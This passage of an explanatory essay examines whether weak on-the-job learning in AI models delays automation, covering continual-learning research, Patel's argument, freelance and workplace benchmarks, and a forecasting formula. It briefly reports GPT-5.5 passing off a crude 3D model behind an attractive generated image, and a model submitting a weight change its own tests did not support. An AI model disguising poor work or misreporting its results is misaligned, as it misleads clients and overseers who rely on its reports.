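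The result concerns isolated facts, which notes already handle well. The method also needs a model with memory slots, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already trained models. It again found fast learning with minimal forgetting, whereas finetuning all the weights severely damaged the models' mathematical reasoning.

### Google's sleep phase

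On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a method that combines several of these ideas. The date is a little misleading as a marker of progress, because a version of the underlying paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), had been public since September 2025. The term "dreaming" can also cause confusion, because Anthropic uses it for rewriting an agent's notes, whereas Google uses it for a process that changes the model's weights.

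The method builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025). Parts of the model update at different speeds, so fast parts absorb recent material and slow parts hold long-term knowledge. During sleep, the software first activates unused weights in a slower part and trains only these weights, so that the enlarged model reproduces what the faster part had learned. In the dreaming phase, the model writes practice material for itself, as in SEAL, but with randomly chosen parts of the network switched on to encourage unusual combinations. The software keeps the most promising pieces and rewards the model for those that improve a test copy of the model.

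On SEAL's reading test, the full method answered 48.9% of questions correctly after one passage and 46.2% after 200, while SEAL scored 46.7% and 43.2% in the same comparison. Without dreaming, the full method's scores fell to 35.7% and 36.2%, so most of the benefit came from the self-written practice material that SEAL had introduced. On the puzzles, the method succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, a difference of three successes if each made 40 attempts.

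A test with two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, is more informative about continual learning. A model that studied both languages in its context window, one after the other, lost most of what it had gained. The version with three consolidation stages translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately. This is good evidence that the method prevents forgetting across two lessons, but a working life contains thousands. A model that stores new knowledge in new weights must also keep growing or eventually run out of them.

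Other 2026 methods also move material from the context window into weights. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) have a model periodically convert recent context into persistent "fast weights" before clearing it, mainly to reduce the computation that long tasks require. *Cortex* (2026) trains a model on rehearsals of how it would use a text later, but leaves learning across successive tasks to future work.

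### Weights against context on the same work

Most of these experiments compare one way of training with another, but for a forecaster it matters more whether training beats keeping the record in context. The Apple study *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 109 tasks in four environments: a software project, a suite of applications, a simulated laboratory and a database. It scored a 9-billion-parameter model on each task before the model could learn from that task. The last column of the table is calculated from the average success rates.

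| What the agent could change | Success rate | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% | – |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 27.1% | −2% |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 12% |
| Context only, best version | 49.4% | 29% |
| Context and weights, best version | 51.6% | 32% |

Learning through context clearly worked better than learning through weights. Combining the two scored higher than context alone, but the difference is too small to mean much by itself. With a different rule for choosing which attempts to keep in context, however, adding reinforcement learning improved the result in all 20 combinations of environment and task order, by 6.3 points on average.

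The researchers' analysis of the agents' steps suggests why the combination helped. Given past solutions, the context-only agent saved time by no longer looking up things it already knew, but it also stopped checking its work. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted repairs without running a single query. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking without bringing back the unnecessary lookups. Training seems better suited to instilling this kind of habit than a record of past answers, although a written instruction to check every repair might also have worked.

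In an earlier experiment, training the weights worked far better than putting examples in context. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an 8-billion-parameter model followed complicated rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them, changing its approach as the first improved. After 100 scenarios, the model that had trained on its experience by self-distillation followed the rules 75.2% of the time. The model with examples in context did so 24.1% of the time, slightly less than a model that had learned nothing.

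Self-distillation easily beat the alternatives in one study but failed when used alone in the other. The difference may come from what the models had to learn. Apple's tasks shared facts about an environment, which are easy to convey in context. The adversarial task required the model to stay steady under pressure from an opponent who kept changing tactics, so earlier examples helped little. The evidence comes from two small models and very different tasks, so this is only a plausible explanation.

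Reinforcement learning in Apple's study also had an advantage that most jobs don't offer. The agent made 16 attempts at a task from the same starting point, and training favoured those that scored above the average. A bookkeeping agent can't send Hartley 16 versions of the same query and see which gets the best reply. Fallah and colleagues excluded this form of reinforcement learning for that reason, and their agent learned from one attempt per scenario.

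### Checking a change before keeping it

A model that updates itself needs a way to reject a bad update. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models direct access to their own weights, along with graded answers and tools for testing changes. Each model altered particular weights by writing code rather than by training, compared its answers before and after, and decided whether to keep the result.

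The 27-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in its best session. It withdrew its changes in five of eight sessions. Much of the improvement seems to have come from fixing a fault, which is closer to repair than to learning from work. The model would repeat itself until it ran out of room, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times.

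The smaller models' failures are more informative about self-checking. A 2-billion-parameter model made no changes. A 4-billion-parameter model made harmful changes and then withdrew them. A 9-billion-parameter model submitted a change that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy dropped from 47.5% to zero. Larger models may be better at detecting when a change has made them worse, but the evidence comes from a handful of sessions, all with an answer key.

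### Why products hold back

All these results come from research models with at most 27 billion parameters. None of this work documents a frontier product that updates its weights from an individual customer's use, and Google Research wrote in late October 2026 that deployed models "remain largely static". This suggests that the practice was not widespread, though it doesn't rule out an unannounced trial. The UK AI Security Institute has proposed watching for these methods, while some forecasters argue that automation doesn't require them.

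One obstacle to updating the weights for each customer is that providers save money by running many customers' requests through a single copy at the same time. Adapters make personal versions cheaper, and *WASP* (2026) describes a system that keeps the main model frozen and updates a separate adapter for each user. But if each adapter is 1.6% of the model's size, a thousand of them would take up about 16 times as much storage as the model. Updating them also requires hardware. Fallah and colleagues used one processor to run their small model and a second to train it.

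If several customers shared the updates, the model might reveal one firm's supplier terms to another, because models can reproduce text from their training. Separate adapters would prevent that, but deletion would still be a problem. If a client asks the bookkeeping firm to erase its records, the firm can delete a note, but it may have to retrain the adapter from the remaining records to be sure that none of the client's data is left in the weights.

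Testing may be the greatest obstacle to updating a deployed model's weights. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback is "loss of certification", not computing time. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals apply to one particular set of weights, so an update puts them in doubt. The paper proposes limiting updates to changes that leave the released file unchanged. That would help with version control, but if the model behaves differently after the update, the old tests still don't cover its new behaviour.

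Such changes carry risks. One fast method uses a second network to turn a document directly into an adapter. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) studied this method's failures in two models, including wrong facts and interference from distracting material. A provider with a million personal adapters could not review each one by hand.

The last obstacle is the pace of new releases. An adapter fits the weights it was trained with, so when the provider replaces the model, someone has to retrain it from saved records, whereas notes written in plain language carry over. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 between March and November 2026. A new model can also make an old lesson unnecessary. In Anthropic's database test, Sonnet 5.5 roughly matched an older model's score without any notes. While base models improve this quickly, spending months training a model on a customer's work may help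 less than waiting for the next model.

### Sutton's case for learning all the time

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that separating training from use is a basic mistake. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argues that people would never have needed the phrase "continual learning" before the current period of AI, because "all learning is continual." His argument rests on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent knows is therefore an approximation that it must keep correcting as it meets new situations. On this view, better notes and larger training runs don't remove the need for a system that learns as it acts. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build one.

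Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", citing the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm, which Dohare and colleagues presented in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), regularly resets a small share of a network's least-used units to random values. The resets counter the tendency of ordinary networks to become gradually worse at learning anything new as they train on a long series of tasks.

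The paper addresses a loss of plasticity, whereas forgetting is a failure of stability. Resetting units that do little should leave most old knowledge intact, so the method might help with both. But restoring a network's ability to learn doesn't show that it remembers. The experiments also used much smaller networks than today's language models, on tasks such as recognising images. Sutton may be right that forgetting has a cure, but the language-model results so far show large reductions in forgetting only over short sequences. A convincing test of his claim would put a large model through thousands of updates and then check what it could still do.

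## Does weak on-the-job learning hold back automation?

The more of a job people can learn only by doing it, the longer models' weak on-the-job learning will delay its automation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks a large part of most jobs can be learned only this way, and that automation will have to wait until models can learn this way too.

### Patel's argument

Patel made the case in an essay that the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) published in June. He had spent, by his estimate, more than a hundred hours building small tools out of language models to help produce his show. They cleaned up automatic transcripts, suggested clips to post and helped to draft essays. He rated them five out of ten, which impressed him, but they never got better. Rewriting the instructions produced nothing like the improvement he saw in his human editors, who noticed small things about what the audience liked and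 adjusted their work. So he still paid a person to do the transcripts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of a worker's value comes from knowledge of the workplace and feedback gathered over months.
2. Models do not gather this knowledge.
3. Longer context windows and written notes do not replace it.
4. So even very capable models will not automate most jobs until they can learn as people do.

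According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel some months later, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

The conclusion also depends on firms being unable to rearrange their work so that less of it requires such knowledge. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes a reader who questioned this assumption, asking whether large economic effects require humanlike labour or whether firms could get them by fitting different workflows around the labour that models already provide.

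### What an outsider lacks

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has measured on a very small scale how knowing a workplace affects the time work takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses five real issues (bugs and requested changes) from METR's own code, one of them split in two. It compares how long the maintainers, who knew the code, took to resolve each issue with how long skilled outside contractors took on some of the same issues. The maintainers then marked the results as if reviewing a colleague's work. The table shows the four cases with times for both groups, along with the ratios and extra time calculated from them.

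| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| 9 (second part) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues say the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers, which matches the times. But three of the four jobs took a maintainer only five minutes, and one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task. The contractor on issue 8 also hadn't finished, because the work got a mark of 0.25, which means it still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

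The extra time varies much less than the ratio. Contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainer, whether the job was a five-minute fix or a twenty-minute one. This looks more like a fixed period of getting oriented than a permanent handicap, and it would hardly matter on a week-long project.

Other timings by Kwa and colleagues show a similar pattern. Annotators had estimated how long each fix in a public collection of software issues would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Four fixes rated at under 15 minutes took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. Six issues are too few to settle the matter, but they show no sign that outsiders fall further behind as the work gets longer.

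Some of the contractors' extra time also had nothing to do with METR. They stopped to ask what DVC (a tool for managing data) was or to remind themselves how a common statistical method worked, and a language model already has that knowledge.

The timings mostly leave out knowledge that takes months to acquire. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer who remembers past bugs in the same software, knows where to look, and can judge whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A newcomer can learn where to look by reading the code for an afternoon. The organisation's preferences are harder to learn, but an isolated fix seldom depends on them. New software engineers often take weeks to become useful, and Mowshowitz adds that in many jobs a new employee doesn't repay the cost of hiring and training for years. Patel is probably right that experience in a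 job is valuable, but METR's figures mainly measure how much being new slows people down.

METR also tried GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the same issues. They performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Issue 11 only required adding simple comments to ten files, yet the models failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. They had knowledge of the tools but handled the wider codebase poorly. These models are now about two years old.

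### Whether models gather what they need

Patel's experience shows that a model can pick up a preference quickly. When he wrote an essay with one, the model's first few paragraphs were bad. He rewrote a paragraph and showed it to the model, and the model's next suggestions were good. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended.

This was a fair complaint in June 2025. In February 2026 Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, and other users reported that coding agents were reusing lessons from old projects. Ball thought these were the kind of insights a software engineer would pick up over weeks or months of work. He concluded that in-context learning could close more of the gap than he had realised, without a new type of model.

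Ball's account is one user's report, and it depends on his disk holding some trace of the lesson. Code preserves a good record of the work that went into it, but Patel's reasons for preferring one clip to another are lost unless somebody writes them down. Still, in Anthropic's later experiments, agents saved rules they had tested and used them in new sessions, which makes it hard to argue that models accumulate nothing from their work. The remaining disagreement is about how much they accumulate and how reliably.

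Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described the gap between how people and models learn on the job as one of degree in a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing, on their own or from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning could do much the same for a model, using outside feedback and the model's own judgment. Greenblatt thinks it currently works less well because models are worse than people at checking their own work and learn less from each example. He expects models to keep improving at both.

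The weakness in self-checking is easy to demonstrate. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge for freelance work that opened each file and decided whether a client would accept it. The Center adjusted the judge until it agreed with human evaluators about the overall pass rate of earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
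|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge approved. An agent that learned from such approvals would mostly learn to repeat unacceptable work. In one case GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture of it from an image generator, and a judge would have to open the 3D model to discover the deception. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help an agent choose between two attempts even when it couldn't tell whether either was good enough.

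Learning little from each example is a more serious problem in a job than in a laboratory. If the finance director comments on the bookkeeping agent's list of exceptions once a week, the agent gets about fifty comments a year. A method that needs five thousand comments is useless to that firm, even if it differs from human learning only in degree. Greenblatt replies that there are ways around the shortage, such as generating practice tasks or using far more computation on each comment. He also thought that simple finetuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably have fixed Patel's transcript tools, and that the obstacle was that no product made this easy to do.

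### Whether notes and examples are enough

Patel doubts that notes can replace experience. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one. The instructions improve, but no student learns to play. He also complains that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary made during compaction had left out the reason for it.

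These are different problems. The reason for the improvement was easy to put into words, but the software lost it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason in a comment beside the code, as human programmers do, so that the model sees it before changing that part. Playing the saxophone is hard to teach in words, so better record-keeping would not help much.

Mowshowitz doubts that the saxophone comparison holds for models. Unlike a series of students, the same model can restart from the same state as often as its user likes. It can also read hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions and write a program for any part of the task that it does badly. These advantages are real where an agent can easily repeat the task, but they help less in a one-time negotiation with a supplier. Writing such a program also takes effort, and Mowshowitz accepts that it wouldn't have been a good use of Patel's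 time.

His answer to the essay-writing example is more persuasive. If one rewritten paragraph improved the model's next suggestion, Patel could save a set of his rewrites and load them at the start of every session. By Patel's account, the knowledge the model lost would fit in a few paragraphs. This doesn't show that six months of an editor's experience would fit as easily.

In February 2026 Mowshowitz predicted that skills and context would mostly solve the problem of weak on-the-job learning, that the result would be "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year. One of his reasons was that a firm that stored lessons in a model's weights would have to keep retraining them as new models came out. The programmer Sean Goedecke makes the same argument.

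Anthropic's database results have largely supported Mowshowitz on facts and procedures, but it is not yet clear whether the same holds for whole jobs. *Prosaic Continual Learning* favours notes, but accepts that while they can give a model the right information, real gains in intelligence are to be expected only from the next generation of models. The right information may be enough for many jobs. The bookkeeper is no more intelligent after six months than on her first day, though she may have learned to spot odd invoices in a way she couldn't write down.

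### Why train skills in advance?

Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), this time pointing to how the leading laboratories spend their money. He describes an industry of suppliers that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers. People don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel says this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that artificial general intelligence is not close if they won't.

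Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this answer misses why people are useful. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so someone would have to build a training process for that laboratory's macrophages, and another for each of her other small tasks.

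The example is a good argument against training a model separately for every task. It is a weaker argument against in-context learning, because the biologist might be able to show a model thirty labelled slides and explain the difficult ones, as she would with a new assistant. This approach would need to be tested.

The argument about spending has a larger gap. Patel accepts that it is cheaper to teach models to use browsers and other common tools once, in training, than to have every copy learn them separately for every customer. He says the real difficulty is skills specific to one company. But the practice environments in his own example teach Excel and web browsers, which are common tools. Firms prefer to hire accountants who already know Excel, even though an intelligent recruit could learn it on the job. Similarly, a lab that expected its models to learn quickly from experience could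 still sensibly spend a great deal on skills that nearly every customer wants.

A laboratory might also pay for such training because it is unsure when better learning will arrive and can sell the skills now. The spending is therefore some evidence that laboratories don't expect to solve the problem within months, but it is only weak evidence of what they expect over several years. Patel himself expected a laboratory to release something in 2026 that it called continual learning, and thought it would be real progress but far short of human ability. Anthropic's memory folders and its "dreaming" feature fit that description fairly well.

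### What freelance projects measure

Patel also rejects the common explanation that firms are slow to adopt new technology. He argues that firms hire strangers all the time, and that a model with human abilities would be easier to hire because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. He points out that AI laboratories' revenue was about four orders of magnitude below what the world pays its knowledge workers.

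Revenue that low suggests that models were not replacing many workers in 2025, but it doesn't show that poor learning was the reason. Greenblatt thought something else was the main limit for most useful tasks. He said models at the time couldn't match software engineers who had three hours to work, usually because the models got confused or were bad at acting on their own. Three hours is too short for long experience in the job to explain much of the difference.

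The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the source of the projects that the AI judge marked, can be used to separate these limits. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, in fields ranging from jewellery design and architecture to animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

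When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 4.2%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, equivalent to about 99 projects.

The rise came from changes to the agents' setup as well as from better models. For its mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the work before delivery, because the working agents tended to overrate their own work. The default budget was $50 per project, but Fable 5 got $150 because its tokens cost more. Agents can use the critic's feedback within a project, but the setup gives them no way to carry lessons from one project to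 the next.

The selected projects require almost no such lessons. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each project's brief and files contained enough information to finish the job. They excluded work that required dealing with other people, and work such as search engine optimisation whose results take time to appear. They found that Upwork's list of freelance categories suited their projects better than a standard classification of long-term occupations, and the final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

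The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore strong evidence that agents can automate much one-off work without learning across projects. It also supports Greenblatt's view that something else was holding models back, since the agents of 2025 failed nearly all of these projects even though they had the necessary information. But Mazeika and colleagues had excluded what Patel thinks most jobs consist of, so even a score of 100% would not refute him.

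The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken professionals longer. But the length of a project also doesn't measure experience with a client. A designer can spend a hundred hours on an animation for a client she has never met and will not work for again.

### Tests closer to a real job

Researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own organisation's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate their jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Unlike the freelance projects, these tasks require a model to find out for itself much of what it needs to know. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the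 standards that Epoch applies to its staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, a November follow-up that included these two newer models, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for an employee.

So the model that completed about two-fifths of the freelance projects still fell short in an actual workplace. This gap is expected if Patel is right, but there are other possible explanations. Epoch may be more demanding than a typical freelance client, or the model may lack research judgment that it couldn't gain from any amount of time there. To find out, the researchers could give the same tasks to a model that had kept notes on six months of Epoch's work and the editors' comments. If its score rose to an employee's level, lack of experience would have been the problem. If its score barely changed, either the model was failing for other reasons or notes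 were a poor substitute for working there.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

### Automating research first

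AI research is the most important job to automate, because automating it could speed up progress on everything else, including learning. Greenblatt expects AI companies to automate it fully before models match the best human learners. Companies can compensate for slow learning by building many practice environments, using large amounts of computation where feedback is scarce, and training one model on far more experience than any person could have. The cost of that training is spread over every copy of the model.

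He supports this with a rough calculation. The human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon:

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If models could learn as much from each computational operation as the best people do, a single training run would be worth thousands of lifetimes of learning, and the resulting model would be vastly superhuman almost at once. Matching human learning efficiency is therefore a very high bar. Models could automate a great deal, including research, while still well below it.

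In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that research will accelerate once AI can do the work of excellent programmers, and that a method of flexible learning that might otherwise have taken years could then follow within months.

Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could solve this problem, which researchers have worked on for most of a century. He compares the idea to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume.

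But a researcher can invent a method for producing an ability without having that ability, just as engineers who cannot fly design aircraft. The claim that models lack the basic ability is also harder to defend now, since the best of them learn small unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. Patel's doubt is a stronger objection to the idea that research is mainly programming. Researchers spend years learning which experiments are worth running, and if that judgment comes only from long experience, people would still have to choose the experiments after the programming was automated. Research would still speed up, but by less than Kokotajlo expects.

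### Where the argument fits

Patel's argument hardly applies to work that comes with a complete brief and ends on delivery, such as a logo, a floor plan or a one-time analysis of a dataset. Where models still fail at such work, they need more skill, and better learning across jobs would help but isn't essential.

Weak on-the-job learning does little to hold back automation of jobs whose local knowledge is written down or easy to write down. These include much software maintenance and the bookkeeping agent's work on supplier accounts. A newcomer has to learn once how the workplace operates, but a model can read quickly, and a note about a supplier's freight charges is as useful for the fiftieth account as it was for the fourth. Good notes could remove most of the model's disadvantage.

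The argument fits best where good work is defined by somebody's taste or an organisation's unwritten priorities, and feedback is rare or slow. Patel's editors are an example, and so is a manager who has to know which colleague's objections to take seriously. The knowledge these jobs require is hard to write down, and a model that misjudges its own work can't easily make up for the missing feedback with practice. Some of the value of long service also comes from relationships rather than learning. A client may trust the bookkeeper because they have known each other for ten years, and a model with all the bookkeeper's knowledge would still lack that relationship.

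Most jobs mix tasks that need long experience with tasks that don't, so the unstated assumption about rearranging work matters. Suppose ten bookkeepers spend four-fifths of their time on accounts that a stranger could do from good instructions. If agents took over those accounts, two people could do the remaining work that needs long experience. The firm would have automated eight jobs' worth of work without any model learning as a person does.

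However, handing work to a model also takes time. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review one attempt by a model. Delegating a task saves time only if the model's chance of success, multiplied by the time an experienced person would have needed, exceeds the review time. A success rate of 18% is enough for a twenty-minute fix, but a five-minute fix requires more than 70%, not counting the time spent explaining the task. Patel's argument therefore still largely holds for an experienced employee who makes dozens of five-minute decisions a day, each depending on something she learned months earlier, because her work is hard to hand over one task at a time.

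## How much weight a forecast should give it

Forecasters who agree that today's models learn poorly on the job can still disagree about how far this should push back the forecast date of a milestone. They may differ over whether the milestone requires better learning, or how soon better learning would arrive once models had everything else the milestone requires. A short formula separates these two questions.

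### The calculation

For any milestone and any date:

P(milestone) = P(rest ready) × [P(not needed) + P(needed) × P(arrived | rest ready)]

"Rest ready" means that by the date, models have every other ability the milestone requires. "Needed" means that the milestone can't happen without better on-the-job learning than models have now. "Arrived" means that on-the-job learning good enough for the milestone exists by the date. The vertical bar means "given that".

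Suppose there is a 60% chance that the rest is ready, a 50% chance that the milestone needs better learning, and a 40% chance that such learning has arrived if the rest is ready. These inputs are invented to show how the formula works:

0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.42

A forecaster who ignored the missing ability would say 0.60. One who treated it as strictly necessary would say 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If progress elsewhere also improved learning, raising the chance that the ability arrives from 0.4 to 0.9, the forecast would be 0.57. The weakness would then barely lower the forecast, even though today's models learn just as poorly.

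The weakness lowers the forecast by this fraction:

discount = P(needed) × [1 − P(arrived | rest ready)]

The discount is 30% in the first case and 5% in the second. It is the probability that the milestone needs better learning multiplied by the probability that such learning will come late, so it is large only if both are high. A poor score on a learning benchmark today is only indirect evidence that either is high.

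To turn the discount into a delay, the forecaster needs figures for several dates. Suppose that at the end of three successive years, the chance that the rest is ready is 50%, 60% and 70%, and the chance that on-the-job improvement has arrived is 30%, 40% and 50%. If the chance that the milestone needs on-the-job improvement stays at 50%, the forecasts for the milestone are 32.5%, 42% and 52.5%. The forecast then reaches 50% about nine months into the third year instead of at the end of the first, a delay of about 21 months. If the chance of arrival were 90% throughout, the delay would be about three months.

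The formula assumes that whether the milestone needs better learning is independent of the other inputs, which may be wrong. If a job needs better learning because its local knowledge is hard to capture, such learning is probably also hard to build. Suppose the chance that better learning arrives is 20% if the milestone needs it and 60% if it doesn't. The average is still 40%, but the forecast falls from 0.42 to 0.36. On the other hand, companies would spend far more on learning if it were the last obstacle to a very large market, so it would arrive sooner in the cases where it was needed.

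### Counting the weakness twice

A forecaster will usually use a trend to estimate when the rest will be ready, then apply the discount. This works if the trend leaves out the need to learn on the job. The Remote Labor Index mostly does, because every project comes with a complete brief.

Trends measured in real workplaces already reflect how well AI models learn on the job. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, originally relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the coding tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures: how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and revenue. If a coding agent forgets what an engineer taught it last week, the engineer saves less time and the customer pays less, which lowers both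 measures. A forecaster who gets 42% from such a trend and then cuts that figure by 30% for weak learning, to 29%, has counted the weakness twice.

The two kinds of trend can differ widely. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Poor learning may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it, because real work also has vaguer instructions and results that are harder to check.

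It may still be reasonable to give a workplace trend slightly less weight. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least local knowledge, so the trend could slow when those tasks run out.

### Treating learning as present or absent

Models can learn on the job to different degrees, which the word "arrived" obscures. In Anthropic's database test, saved notes gave the newest models 53% to 60% of the improvement available to them. That may be enough for the supplier accounts, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could replace Patel's video editors.

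So the forecaster has to decide what level of learning the milestone requires before estimating when it will arrive. Someone might think there is a 95% chance that, by a certain date, agents will reliably reuse facts and procedures, a 50% chance that they will learn a manager's preferences from occasional comments, and a 20% chance that they will match a person with six months in the job. If there is a 50% chance that the milestone requires the level in question, the discounts are 2.5%, 25% and 40%. These inputs are also invented, but they show how much the discount depends on the level of learning the forecaster has in mind.

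AI models can also automate some work with only partial learning, or even with no further learning. Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. That is far below what some of his guests expected, but still well above zero.

### Using one weight for everything

In the next table, only the chance that the milestone needs better learning varies. The chance that the rest is ready stays at 60%, and the chance of arrival stays at 40%.

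| Milestone | Chance that it needs better learning | Discount | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | 20% | 12% | 53% |
| Remote work in general | 50% | 30% | 42% |
| A single job that depends on years of experience | 90% | 54% | 28% |

The figures are illustrative, but the order follows from how much each kind of work depends on experience in one organisation.

The other inputs would differ too, and a forecaster can't use the 0.9 for every milestone. Automated researchers might invent a better way for models to learn, which would later help with remote work. But if research can't be automated without better learning, a method that only automated researchers would find would come too late to help automate research. Partly automated research could reduce this difference between the milestones, since AI can help researchers improve how models learn before it can replace them.

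### What forecasters have said

Published forecasts differ in both what they predict and when they expect it to happen. The table includes forecasts from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic.

| Date | Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel | AI "learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work | Even odds by 2032 |
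| June 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| June 2025 | Ryan Greenblatt | "Things going crazy" because of AI | Median of roughly 2032 |
| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | Agents overcome several weaknesses, including the lack of continual learning | About a decade |
| December 2025 | Sholto Douglas | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | Probably in 2026 |
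| February 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Skills and context mostly solve it, and this becomes clear | Within the year |

Patel and Kokotajlo agree on more than their dates suggest. Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email. In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast page, Kokotajlo wrote that this roughly matched his own expectation of superhuman coding by early 2028. He thought their one serious disagreement was about learning, which Patel expected to take about four more years and Kokotajlo expected faster research to deliver "later that same year". In the formula, they nearly agree on when the other capabilities will be ready but disagree about the chance that learning will have arrived by then.

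Greenblatt's date is close to Patel's, but Greenblatt doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. A published median therefore doesn't show how much weight the forecaster gave to learning. Anyone adjusting another person's forecast for weak learning should first find out whether the forecast already accounts for it.

Developers had been increasing the computation used to train leading models more than fourfold a year. Patel argues that limits on chips, electricity and money will prevent them from keeping up this pace after about 2030, so he expects the yearly chance of artificial general intelligence to fall sharply after this decade. If he is right, a two-year delay in on-the-job learning could push the forecast date for general intelligence back by more than two years, because the remaining work would fall in a period of slower progress.

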